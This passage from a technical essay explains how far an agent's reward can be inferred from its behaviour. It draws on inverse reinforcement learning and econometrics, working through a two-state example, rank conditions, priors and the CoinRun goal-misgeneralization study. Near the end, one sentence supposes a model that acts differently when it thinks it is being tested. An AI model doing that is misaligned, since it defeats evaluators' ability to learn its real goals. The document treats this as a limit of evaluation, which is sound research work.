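One of Gao's examples is a model of friendships. Two people become friends if their combined sociability, plus a term for how well they match, exceeds a random hurdle. Adding 1 to everyone's sociability and 2 to every hurdle leaves the friendships unchanged, and the new numbers still satisfy the model. Subtracting the first person's sociability from everyone's, and twice that amount from every hurdle, also leaves the friendships unchanged. But the model assumes that people are independent draws from one population, and after the subtraction the first person's sociability is always zero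 while everyone else's contains a common term. This second description is observationally equivalent to the original but not modelling equivalent.

For the two-state system, rewards of −0.28 for switching from A and 0.72 for staying in B also fit the log if the discount factor is 0.9. An analyst can rule out this alternative if they know that the discount factor is 0.5, but not if they chose 0.5 because the software needed a number.

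Gao assumes the model is right, which is reasonable when asking which conventions are harmless. But if the model is wrong, the smaller class doesn't show how much we know about a system's goal.

### Anchoring one action

The econometricians' convention of setting one reference action's reward to zero in each state is an *anchor-action normalisation*. Kang gives a procedure for finding the other rewards. By the softmax rule, the value of the anchor action $a_s$ is $V(s)+\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$. Since its immediate reward is zero, its value is also the discounted value of the next state. Hence

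$$V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_s]-\log\pi(a_s\mid s).$$

If switching is the anchor, this gives $V(A)=0.5\,V(B)+0.53$ and $V(B)=0.5\,V(A)+1.58$. The solution is $V(A)=1.76$ and $V(B)=2.46$, which leads to Reward 1. If staying is the anchor, the result is Reward 2. So setting the reward for switching to 0 selects a different goal from setting the reward for staying to 0, even though both look like equally harmless conventions.

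Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. In their survey of models of competing firms, *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) warn that setting one action's payoff to zero is not harmless when decisions have later consequences. Both points are right because a model with the wrong anchor can fit the log perfectly and still mispredict behaviour once conditions change, as Rawat and Rust also warn.

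We can also leave the payoffs for staying free. Every reward in the family then satisfies

$$\begin{aligned} r(A,\text{switch})&=2\,r(A,\text{stay})-r(B,\text{stay})+1,\\ r(B,\text{switch})&=2\,r(B,\text{stay})-r(A,\text{stay})-2. \end{aligned}$$

### The blocked door

Suppose somebody blocks the door out of A. The system can still try to switch from A, but it stays there whatever it does. Suppose also that it knows this, and that its reward for the switch action doesn't depend on where it ends up.

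Both actions at A now have the same future, so only their immediate rewards matter. The log-odds of attempting to switch are

$$D=r(A,\text{switch})-r(A,\text{stay})=1+r(A,\text{stay})-r(B,\text{stay}).$$

Before the change, both rewards predicted that the system would attempt to switch 59% of the time. After the change, $D=0$ under Reward 1 and the predicted rate is 50%, while $D=1$ under Reward 2 and the predicted rate is 73%. Other rewards in the family can give $D$ any value, so the predicted probability can be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

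The two rewards also lead to different predictions for B, where nothing has been altered. Before the change, the system stayed there 79% of the time. Under Reward 1, this rises to 82%, because a system that leaves B can no longer return to collect its reward. Under Reward 2, it falls to 73%, because the system can now go to A and earn 1 each time it tries to leave. An analyst who picked one of these rewards for convenience could be wrong even about whether the system will stay at B more or less often.

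Limiting the size of the rewards narrows the prediction. Suppose all four rewards lie between −1 and 1, in units where the temperature is 1. Let $x$ be the reward for staying in A and $y$ the reward for staying in B, so $D=1+x-y$.

For the upper bound, the reward for switching from A can't exceed 1, so $2x-y\le0$. The reward for switching from B can't be below −1, so $x-2y\le-1$. Adding these gives $3x-3y\le-1$, so $D\le\tfrac23$. Equality holds at $x=\tfrac13$ and $y=\tfrac23$.

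For the lower bound, the reward for switching from A can't be below −1, so $x\ge\tfrac12y-1$. Then $x-y\ge-\tfrac12y-1$, which is at least −1.5 because $y$ can't exceed 1. So $D\ge-0.5$, attained at $x=-0.5$ and $y=1$.

The log-odds correspond to probabilities between about 0.38 and 0.66, so the system may attempt the blocked door either more often or less often than it attempted the open one.

This range is only as reliable as the limit used to derive it. Reward 2 gives −2 for switching from B, so the limit excludes it and its prediction of 73%. If the rewards could lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the range would be 0.21 to 0.79. In Gao's terms, the limit is a substantive restriction because it includes some members of an equivalence class and excludes others. It therefore needs a justification, such as knowledge of the rewards a developer used in training.

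Economists now compute bounds like these for much larger models. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues start from the finding that only a narrow set of predictions is point-identified, then add mild restrictions that gradually shrink the range of possible answers. They find each bound by optimisation and apply the method to firms' decisions about exporting.

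### Changes whose effects we can predict

Not every change to the environment causes this trouble. The table gives the predictions of both rewards for several changes to the two-state system.

| Change | Action | Before | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 for staying in A | Stay in A | 41% | 73% | 73% |
| No option to switch from B | Switch from A | 59% | 55% | 55% |
| Every reward doubled | Stay in B | 79% | 95% | 95% |
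| Only the reward for staying in B doubled | Stay in B | 79% | 95% | 79% |
| Discount factor reduced to 0 | Switch from A | 59% | 50% | 73% |
| Door out of A blocked | Attempt to switch from A | 59% | 50% | 73% |

The two rewards differ by potential shaping, which depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. If those stay the same, adding a fixed bonus to both rewards doesn't change the difference between them, so they still predict the same behaviour. The same is true if an option is removed, which doesn't change the shaping of the remaining actions, or if every reward is doubled, which also doubles the shaping.

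In the fourth row, the size of the change depends on the unidentified reward. Doubling the payoff for staying in B adds 1 under Reward 1 and nothing under Reward 2. In the last two rows, the payoffs are unchanged, but the old shaping terms no longer cancel because the discount factor or the transitions are different.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives the general conditions under which the effect of a change can be predicted. If only the payoffs change, the effect is predictable whatever the transitions are when the change adds amounts specified in advance, multiplies every payoff by the same number, or shifts every payoff by the same amount. The effect of any other change to the payoffs is identified only under restrictions on the transitions that the analyst has to check. The effect of removing an action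 is identified if the remaining actions still lead to the same states with the same probabilities. The effect of adding an action is usually not identified, unless its payoffs and transitions are suitable combinations of those of existing actions.

For a change in transitions alone, they show that behaviour is identified only if the matrix

$$(I-\gamma F_a)(I-\gamma F_J)^{-1}$$

stays the same for every action $a$ other than the anchor $J$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $F_a$ contains the transition probabilities under action $a$. For the two-state system with staying as the anchor, the row for A is $(2,-1)$ before we block the door and $(1,0)$ afterwards. The first pair contains the coefficients in the earlier formula for $r(A,\text{switch})$. The second pair shows what they would have to be for every reward in the family to agree about the blocked door.

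Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the practical consequences of these conditions by simulating a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. The firm's behaviour doesn't separately reveal its entry cost, its fixed running cost and the scrap value it gets on leaving, so analysts usually set one of these to zero. If they set the fixed cost to zero, running the firm looks very profitable, so the estimated entry cost and scrap value must be large to explain why firms don't all enter and stay. A subsidy that pays a percentage of the entry cost then appears to cause far more entry and exit than it really would. If they set the scrap value to zero instead, the subsidy's predicted effect can have the wrong sign.

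Kalouptsidi and colleagues' second application uses data on American farmland, where an earlier model had set some of the costs of changing land use to zero. They estimated those costs using resale prices and rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both versions of the model still predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, because that effect is identified. But they predicted changes in opposite directions when the cost of replanting rose, as it might under a fertiliser tax.

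Predicting behaviour is also easier than predicting whether the agent will be better off. If we double every reward, both versions of the two-state system stay in B 95% of the time, but the value of being in B rises by 1.65 under Reward 1 and falls by 0.35 under Reward 2. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for identifying the change in welfare. Additive changes are the safest, because both can be identified.

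Even additive changes lose this protection when other agents respond. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, a bonus that changes one firm's behaviour also changes its rivals' environment, much as altered transition probabilities would. The rivals' best response then depends on payoffs that the data don't identify. The same reasoning would apply to several AI systems that adapt to one another.

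### Using an inferred reward

People often infer a reward so that they can use it, for example to train another system. Skalse and colleagues consider this safe when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. If the data are too ambiguous for that, more sophisticated processing can't help, because anything computed from the data inherits the ambiguity.

Finding an optimal policy for the same environment meets this standard. Going to B and staying there is optimal under both Reward 1 and Reward 2, even though they differ on what makes B good. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study are good enough for this purpose. An exception is a set of error-free comparisons, which reveal only the order of the outcomes. If a person ranks three outcomes, utilities of 0, 1 and 10 fit the ranking, and so do 0, 9 and 10. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes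 is better than the middle outcome under the first set of utilities but worse under the second.

Applying the reward to a new environment is much less safe. Skalse and colleagues show that if the reward can also depend on where an action leads, then for any expected values we choose for the actions whose transitions have changed, some reward has those values and still fits the original behaviour. In the blocked-door example, the log contains no case in which the system tried to switch from A and stayed there. A reward of 5 or −5 for that event would fit equally well, even if the observer had fixed every other reward. If all rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the predicted range widens from 0.38–0.66 to 0.18–0.88.

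This result is stronger than the earlier one because it allows more kinds of reward. The difference matters only if the system might care about succeeding as well as trying. Assuming that the system cares only about the action narrows the range, but the log can't justify that assumption.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

We assumed that the system knows the door is blocked. A system that still believes the door is open will try to switch 59% of the time under either reward. To forecast an agent's behaviour in a new environment, we therefore need to know its beliefs as well as its goal.

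In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much uncertainty beliefs alone can cause. They assume that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise and that the AI always takes the action it believes is best. They also assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer doesn't know the AI's internal model of how those effects come about.

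In their example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise the share of patients with a good outcome. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have high blood pressure whichever treatment they receive. Of all patients, 20% have both high blood pressure and a good outcome under treatment 0, and 40% do under treatment 1. The AI must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them high blood pressure.

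For the 40% who would have had high blood pressure anyway, the drug changes nothing, so the AI's beliefs about them match the observed results. The data never show the other 60% with high blood pressure, and the AI might believe that any share of them, from none to all, would do well under a given treatment. It could therefore expect any success rate from 20% to 80% for treatment 0, and from 40% to 100% for treatment 1.

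In the AI's internal model, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be as low as $0.4-0.8=-0.4$, and the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as $0.2-1.0=-0.8$. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't exclude either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the same observations. Treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time in the first model, while the rates are 40% and 80% in the second.

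An AI is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Predictability depends on how common the new condition was in the old data. Suppose that 80% of patients already had high blood pressure, and that within this group treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The AI must then expect treatment 1 to succeed at least 80% of the time and treatment 0 at most $40+20=60\%$ of the time, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

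Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds are exact, meaning that whenever their condition for ruling out a decision fails, some internal model makes that decision optimal. An evaluator can therefore improve the forecast only by learning something else about the AI or by ruling out one of its possible beliefs on other grounds. The result is optimistic in assuming a known goal and perfect optimisation, since a real evaluator may be unsure of the goal, the beliefs and the amount of noise at once.

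### Priors along an unidentified direction

A Bayesian analysis always produces a probability distribution, even for a quantity that the data can't reveal. Return to Ana and Ben, whose log of drafts determines the sum of the weights on accuracy and approval but not the difference. Let $t=a+b$ and $d=a-b$. The probability of the data depends only on $t$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$p(t,d\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;p(\text{data}\mid t)\,p(t)\,p(d\mid t).$$

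The data provide direct evidence only about $t$, so for any given $t$, the distribution of $d$ is the same after seeing the data as before. The overall distribution of $d$ can shift if the prior links $d$ to $t$, but it stops changing once the data have fixed $t$.

Suppose Ana's prior for the accuracy weight $a$ is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and her prior for the approval weight $b$ has mean 0 and the same standard deviation. Ben's priors are the same but with the means swapped. Both then learn from an unlimited log that $a+b=1$. Ana's estimate of $a$ is still 1 and Ben's is still 0, but both standard deviations have fallen from 0.5 to 0.35. Both are more confident, and they disagree as much as before. Someone who saw only Ana's result might conclude that the log had supported her estimate.

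An apparently neutral prior doesn't solve the problem, because its effect depends on the normalisation. Suppose two analysts know the two-state system's choice probabilities exactly and use the same family of rewards. One treats the payoffs for staying as the free parameters and gives each a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other does the same with the payoffs for switching. For the blocked door, the first analyst gets a median prediction of 0.73 with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.98, while the second gets a median of 0.50 with an interval from 0.28 to 0.72.

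Gao argues that a prior added after a normalisation has to make sense for whole equivalence classes, or else it is a further assumption. That assumption may be a good one, and if we know which rewards developers typically use, we should use that knowledge. But the prediction then depends partly on the assumption, and if the assumption is wrong, more behaviour of the same kind won't correct it. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with a different reasonable prior. If the answer changes and collecting more data doesn't bring the two results together, the prior is determining the answer.

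### Planning for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a method that needs no prior. They observe that most reward-learning algorithms pick an arbitrary reward that fits and then act as if it were the true one. This gives no reason to expect a good result and no estimate of how bad the result could be. They suggest choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest:

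$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;L(r,x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit, $x$ is the decision, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss if $r$ is the true reward. The resulting number measures how uninformative the data are for that decision.

Suppose we need a single forecast for the blocked door and want to keep the largest possible error as small as we can. With rewards between −1 and 1, the best forecast is the midpoint of the range, 0.52, which can't be wrong by more than 0.14. A forecast based on an arbitrary reward from the same set could be wrong by 0.28. With no limit on the rewards, the best forecast is 0.5 and the possible error approaches 0.5, so the log doesn't help us make this forecast.

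Suppose an operator has to choose actions at the blocked door on the system's behalf. Depending on which reward within the limits is true, attempting to switch could be worse than staying by up to 0.5 per step, or better by up to 0.67. An operator who always stays therefore risks losing up to 0.67 per step, and one who always attempts to switch risks losing up to 0.5. Attempting to switch with probability 4/7 reduces the largest expected loss to 0.29 per step.

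Guaranteeing a result in the worst case can mean giving up a better result in more likely cases, and the worst case may be a strange reward that nobody believes in. Weighing the cases by probability, as a Bayesian would, is better if the probabilities have some basis. Lazzati and Metelli plan for the worst case because they assume that we know only which rewards fit. The worst-case loss may still be too large to accept, and they say that one must then collect more informative data or settle for a weaker guarantee.

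Their method can also output a reward, but that reward may not fit the behaviour. For the system that either maximises $R$ or systematically minimises $-R$, the reward with the smallest worst-case distance from $R$ and $-R$ is zero everywhere. This limits the error but, like the average of the two, makes the system look indifferent.

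## How to narrow the family with new observations or assumptions

To narrow the two-state system's family of rewards, an observer has to watch the system under different conditions or assume something about its reward. A longer log under the same conditions can't narrow the family, because every reward in it predicts the same log.

Observing the system in a changed environment helps narrow the family because potential shaping depends on where actions lead. If two rewards differ by shaping in one environment, their difference usually isn't shaping in another, so they predict different behaviour there. For example, if the door out of A is blocked, the system should try it 50% of the time under Reward 1 and 73% under Reward 2.

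The standard sample-size formula gives the number of choices needed to separate these rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.73\times0.27}}{0.73-0.50}\right)^2\approx 35.$$

Thirty-five choices at the blocked door provide information that a million choices at the open door can't. They are also easy to collect, since the system stays in A whatever it does. But they provide this information only if the system knows that the door is blocked.

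### The rank condition for two environments

Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine a softmax agent's reward up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "sufficiently different" into a condition that is easy to check and showed that it is necessary as well as sufficient:

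$$\operatorname{rank}\big[E-\gamma P^0,\;E-\gamma P^1\big]=2|S|-1.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each matrix has one row for every state-action pair and one column for every state. A row of $E$ has a 1 in the column of the current state and 0 elsewhere. The same row of $P^0$ contains the next-state probabilities in the first environment, and $P^1$ does the same for the second. The square brackets mean we put the two matrices side by side.

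The columns of $E-\gamma P^0$ span the shaping changes that leave behaviour in the first environment unchanged, and those of $E-\gamma P^1$ do the same for the second. A reward change leaves behaviour unchanged in both environments only if it lies in both spans. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses potentials to state this condition, with identification failing if one potential in the first environment and another in the second give the same shaped reward. Adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour in either environment, so the rank of the combined matrix $[E-\gamma P^0,\ E-\gamma P^1]$ is at most $2|S|-1$. If the rank equals $2|S|-1$, adding a constant is the only reward change that leaves behaviour the same in both.

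For the two-state system with its door open and then blocked, the combined matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0.5&0\\1&-0.5&0.5&0\\0&0.5&0&0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows are for staying in A, switching from A, staying in B and switching from B. The first two columns add up to 0.5 in every row, and so do the last two. That is the only dependence among the columns, so the rank is 3, which equals $2\times2-1$. If we had repeated the first test instead, the last two columns would be copies of the first two and the rank would be 2.

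We can confirm this from the earlier formula for the log-odds of trying the blocked door, $D=1+r(A,\text{stay})-r(B,\text{stay})$. An observed rate of 50% means $D=0$, so the reward for staying in B must be 1 higher than the reward for staying in A, and the reward function is Reward 1 plus a constant. A rate of 73% means $D=1$, which gives Reward 2 plus a constant.

The second log can also come from an agent with the same goal and a different discount factor. A copy of the two-state system that ignored the future would let us distinguish Rewards 1 and 2 just as well as the blocked door, because it too would behave differently under each reward.

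Some features of a reward can't be inferred from behaviour in any environment. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. A bonus for rainy days adds the same amount to every action's value, so it doesn't affect what the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove that when a state variable evolves independently of everything else, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant.

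We can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment without identifying its reward, as long as observing the agent there wouldn't narrow the family of possible rewards any further. Every reward still in the family then predicts the same behaviour. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 400 states, where a wind that the agent can't control pushes it around. After they had observed agents under four wind distributions, observing them under more didn't narrow the family further. The recovered reward was still not the true one, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a new wind distribution.

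### When the condition holds but only just

A rank is either full or not, and a tiny change to the environment can make it full. If the door out of A sticks once in a hundred attempts, the combined matrix has rank 3. We could then work out the system's reward if we knew its choice probabilities exactly, but doing so from a finite log would be very difficult because the predictions of Reward 1 and Reward 2 differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

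*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which this fails badly. An agent has two states and two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, and a reward of 1 for being in state 1. In the first environment, it moves to state 0 with probability 3/4, whichever action it takes. In the second, it moves there with probability 1/4, except that one action in state 0 slightly raises that probability.

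The rank condition holds however small that action's effect is. But in either environment the agent has almost no influence over where it goes, so it chooses almost at random. An agent with the opposite reward, −1 for being in state 1, would behave nearly the same way. An algorithm that accepts any reward under which the observed behaviour is nearly optimal could therefore return the opposite of the true reward. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible value, on a scale where collecting the true reward at every step would be worth 10.

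The first two environments hide nearly the same set of changes to the reward, although they look quite different, with a probability of 0.75 in one and about 0.25 in the other. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this similarity with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines or planes to spaces of any dimension. The changes that each environment hides form such a space. The first angle between the two spaces is always zero, because both contain the constants. The second is zero exactly when the rank condition fails, and the larger it is, the further the condition is from failing.

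The table applies this to the two-state system. The last column gives the number of choices at the door needed to separate Reward 1 from Reward 2, by the same standard as before.

| How often the door out of A fails | Second principal angle | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 19° | 35 |
| 1 time in 10 | 1.4° | about 6,700 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.14° | about 700,000 |

When the angle is small, dividing it by ten multiplies the number of choices by about a hundred. The main theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour has the same form. If the observed agents are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the recovered reward, then the loss from using that reward in any other environment is at most $\hat\varepsilon / (c \sin^2(\theta_2/2))$, where $c$ is a constant and $\theta_2$ is the second angle. This guarantee is weak in practice because $c$ can be extremely small, and they say that $\hat\varepsilon$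 then has to be very small too. A second theorem shows that if even the largest angle between two environments is small, a reward learned in one can safely be used in the other.

Another test of the method used a grid world, with one agent observed in a north wind and another in an east wind. As the winds got stronger, the angle increased, and the recovered reward came closer to the true one and worked better in a south wind.

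Errors in estimated transition probabilities can make a rank look full when it isn't, so Rolland and colleagues give a threshold that the second-smallest singular value of the combined matrix must exceed before one can trust the result. A singular value close to zero means some change to the reward has hardly any effect.

### Choosing what to observe next

An observer can choose the next environment for the information it would give. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the principal-angle theorems and selects the transition probabilities under which to watch the expert. *CRED* (2026) applies the idea to preferences that people state directly. In each round, a robot picks an environment, generates two possible paths through it, asks a person which is better, and updates its estimate of the person's reward. The choice of environment matters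 because the same path can cross different terrain in different environments.

When the observed agent is responding to someone else, the observer may be able to change that other party's behaviour instead. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, give the example of rangers trying to anticipate poachers. If the rangers always patrol the northern site, the poachers may avoid it because of the patrol or because it has few animals, and data collected under that one patrol can't distinguish these reasons. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data from one fixed strategy is enough to plan a good one. Their algorithm varies the strategy to provoke informative responses. The loss from its remaining errors then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many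 interactions.

### Assumptions that narrow the family

When nobody can change the environment, narrowing the family requires assumptions. Some of these are little more than a choice of anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a condition that identifies the reward exactly, namely that a known policy, the anchor, has an expected reward of zero in every state. In the two-state system, anchoring on "always stay" gave Reward 2, and anchoring on "always switch" gave Reward 1. Anchoring on a coin toss between the two gives a third reward, which predicts that the system will try the blocked door 56% of the time. The condition is therefore useful only when there are independent grounds for thinking that a particular policy meets it.

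Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is riskier but easier to check. The two-state log rules it out, since the log-odds of choosing the action that leads to B are 0.35 in one state and 1.35 in the other. If both had been 0.35, the log would have been consistent with the assumption, which would then have determined the reward up to a constant, with being in B worth 0.70 more than being in A. Cao and colleagues show that the assumption doesn't always determine the reward this closely. For example, if a system alternates between day and night states whatever it does, and its discount factor is 0.5, adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting 2 from every night-time reward doesn't change its choices.

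Logs from agents with different discount factors can identify a shared reward, but only if the observer knows those factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the observer has them wrong. Either no reward fits, or exactly one does (up to a constant), and it may be the wrong one. For example, suppose two copies of the two-state system have Reward 1, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0, and the observer takes the first factor to be 0.9. One reward fits both logs perfectly, and it gives 0.69 for staying in B and −0.31 for leaving. Nothing in the fit reveals the mistake. More agents would help, since Yao and colleagues found that with more than two, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit.

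Economic theory often restricts the shape of a payoff, for instance by requiring that it rise with profitability or that each extra unit add less than the one before. Hao and colleagues show that these restrictions become polynomial equations and inequalities in the discount factor. Inequalities give a range of possible values, but enough equations normally leave a finite list, so they can replace a continuous ambiguity with a discrete one.

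In the two-state system, if staying in A and switching from B both have a reward of 0, the log implies that switching from A has a reward of $0.35-0.70\gamma$. Assuming that this reward is also 0 gives $\gamma=0.5$. The weaker assumption that it is at most 0 gives only $\gamma\ge0.5$, but many people would accept it more readily, and it still rules out half of the range of $\gamma$.

Another option is to assume the reward is built from a short list of known features. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm deciding how much to invest, with 400 states and a productivity level it couldn't influence. Behaviour in two environments was not enough to identify an unrestricted reward, because the rank was 552 and the condition requires 799. When the reward had to be a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the same two environments were enough to identify all three weights exactly.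 This result depends on having the right features. If the firm also cared about its reputation, the analysis would have no weight for it.

One can also prefer sparse rewards, whose entries are mostly zero. Reward 1 is the only reward that fits the two-state log and has three zeros. Its sparsity would be a good reason to choose it if the system's designers tended to reward one thing at a time, but a poor one if they tended to reward arrivals and penalise departures. For rewards that vary over time, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use two related preferences, one for the reward that changes least often and one for the reward that needs the fewest features.

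### Why simplicity is not enough

Assuming sparsity reflects a broader hope that the simplest explanation of the behaviour is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation can't work when we don't know how rational the agent is. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it.

1. Take the shortest explanation, a reward paired with a planner, that produces the observed policy.
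2. Running its planner on its reward generates the policy, so a program for the explanation is also a program for the policy.
3. A few extra lines turn this program into other explanations. One has a perfect maximiser that gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. Another has a perfect minimiser with the opposite reward. A third has no preferences at all and a planner that simply carries out the policy.
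4. The extra lines have a fixed length, however complicated the behaviour is. All three explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest one.
5. The explanation we actually want separates what the agent values from the mistakes it makes. That takes information that the policy alone doesn't contain, so this explanation is probably longer than the other three.

The three explanations are almost as simple as the shortest one, but they can still be much less probable. If we halve the prior probability for every extra bit of program, 20 extra bits make an explanation about a million times less likely. However, the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and another language could reverse the order. The halving rule also counts against the explanation we want if step 5 is right, because that explanation isn't the shortest either.

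Step 5 is the weakest part of the argument because it is the only step qualified by "probably". If an agent contains a compact goal and a general-purpose planner, the shortest description of its behaviour across many situations might be a description of those two parts, and simplicity would then favour the right answer. This seems plausible for a chess program and much less so for a person. Even for the chess program, the description can include both parts without identifying which is the goal. The program "find the best move for White and play it" has almost the same length as "find the worst move for Black's interests, reversed, and play it".

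Another reply is that the same argument would apply to physics, where scientists split what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and one could construct equally odd alternatives. Yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless there. The comparison is fair for prediction, since the odd explanations of an agent also predict its behaviour correctly. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to help the agent, because the maximiser and the minimiser have opposite goals.

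The most practical reply is to assume something about rationality, for example that the agent chooses better options more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that we need such assumptions and can't derive them from observations alone. The theorems about changed environments already make one, since they assume softmax choice or something close to it. Without that assumption, the blocked door wouldn't help determine the reward's sign, because the sign-flipped agent with the opposite of Reward 2 would also try the door 73% of the time.

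### The assumption that the goal stays the same

Every result that combines environments assumes that the agent has the same reward in all of them. Without this assumption, the agent's behaviour when the door is open is evidence about one reward and its behaviour when the door is blocked is evidence about another, so we can't combine the two.

The assumption that the reward is stable can be partly tested. Cao and colleagues prove that either no single reward fits both logs or the reward is known up to a constant. In the two-state example, the two environments provide four log-odds, but the reward has only three unknowns once we ignore the constant, which leaves one observation for a check. If the system tries the blocked door 50% of the time, a stable reward implies that it stays in B 82% of the time. If the system instead has Reward 1 but blocking the door doubles its reward for staying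 in B, it still tries the door 50% of the time but stays in B 97% of the time. No single reward fits both logs in that case, so the observer learns that something has changed.

That something might not be the goal. A wrong behavioural model or a wrong discount factor can also leave no reward that fits.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. A system that switched from Reward 1 to Reward 2 when the door closed would pass, because the first log fits both rewards. A system that hadn't noticed the blockage would also pass. It would go on trying the door 59% of the time and staying in B 79% of the time, so the trivial reward made of log-probabilities would fit both logs exactly, wrongly implying that the system gets everything it wants from the actions themselves. Before drawing any conclusion, the observer should therefore establish separately that the system knows about the change.

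More environments make the check stricter, since a third leaves three observations left over for checking instead of one. Returning to the original environment also helps, because a system whose goal has drifted may no longer behave as it did at first. If the goal may have drifted over time, the method of Shehab and colleagues can help. It works backwards from the end of the record, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain it. This gives the smallest number of changes consistent with the behaviour, which is a lower limit on how often the reward changed. A model with a stable goal might still fail these checks if it acts on that goal differently when it thinks it is being tested.

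If the check fails, an observer who still fits one reward will get a compromise that doesn't describe the system in either environment. It is better to go back to a separate family for each environment, or to allow the reward to change by a limited amount. Suppose the system tries the blocked door 73% of the time, and blocking it may have changed the reward for trying by up to 0.5 in either direction. The reward for staying in B could then be anywhere from 0.5 lower to 0.5 higher than the reward for staying in A. This no longer singles out Reward 2, but it still excludes Reward 1, under which the reward for staying in B is one point higher.

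Sometimes there is no natural limit. If the reward can depend on an action's result as well as on the action, pushing against a blocked door can have its own reward. Reward 1 plus a reward of 1 for doing so predicts the same behaviour as Reward 2, both at the door and in B. The 35 choices would then measure how much the system likes pushing against a blocked door, and we would know no more than before about why it went to B.

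## Judging what a behavioural evaluation shows about goals

Reports on AI systems rarely list every goal that fits the results. They describe tests, give the scores, and conclude that the system has a particular goal. A reader can check that conclusion by asking which goals the evaluators considered, which of those the tests could distinguish, and whether the conclusion holds for every goal that still fits the results.

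### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Touching the coin gave the only reward and ended the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the far end.

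This looks like a contest between two goals, "get the coin" and "reach the far end". Let $R_c$ be a reward of 1 for first touching the coin and $R_e$ a reward of 1 for first reaching the far end. The two are equal on every training level, so for any number $w$ the mixture

$$R_w = w\,R_c+(1-w)\,R_e$$

is equal to both of them. The training levels therefore fit a continuous family of goals. It includes an even split, and also $w=2$, which gives 2 for the coin and −1 for reaching the far end. More levels of the same design don't help, just as repeating an environment adds nothing to the rank of the combined matrix.

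Moving the coin does help. An agent that has run past the coin and reached the far end already has its reward for getting there, but it can still earn $w$ by going back for the coin. If $w$ is positive, however small, a perfect maximiser goes back. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and showed an agent in this position that kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

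For a perfect maximiser, that rules out every mixture with a positive weight on the coin. But the agent had never encountered a coin on its left in training, so it may never have learned to turn back, or to recognise a coin anywhere but at the end. An agent that wanted the coin but had either of these limitations could behave the same way.

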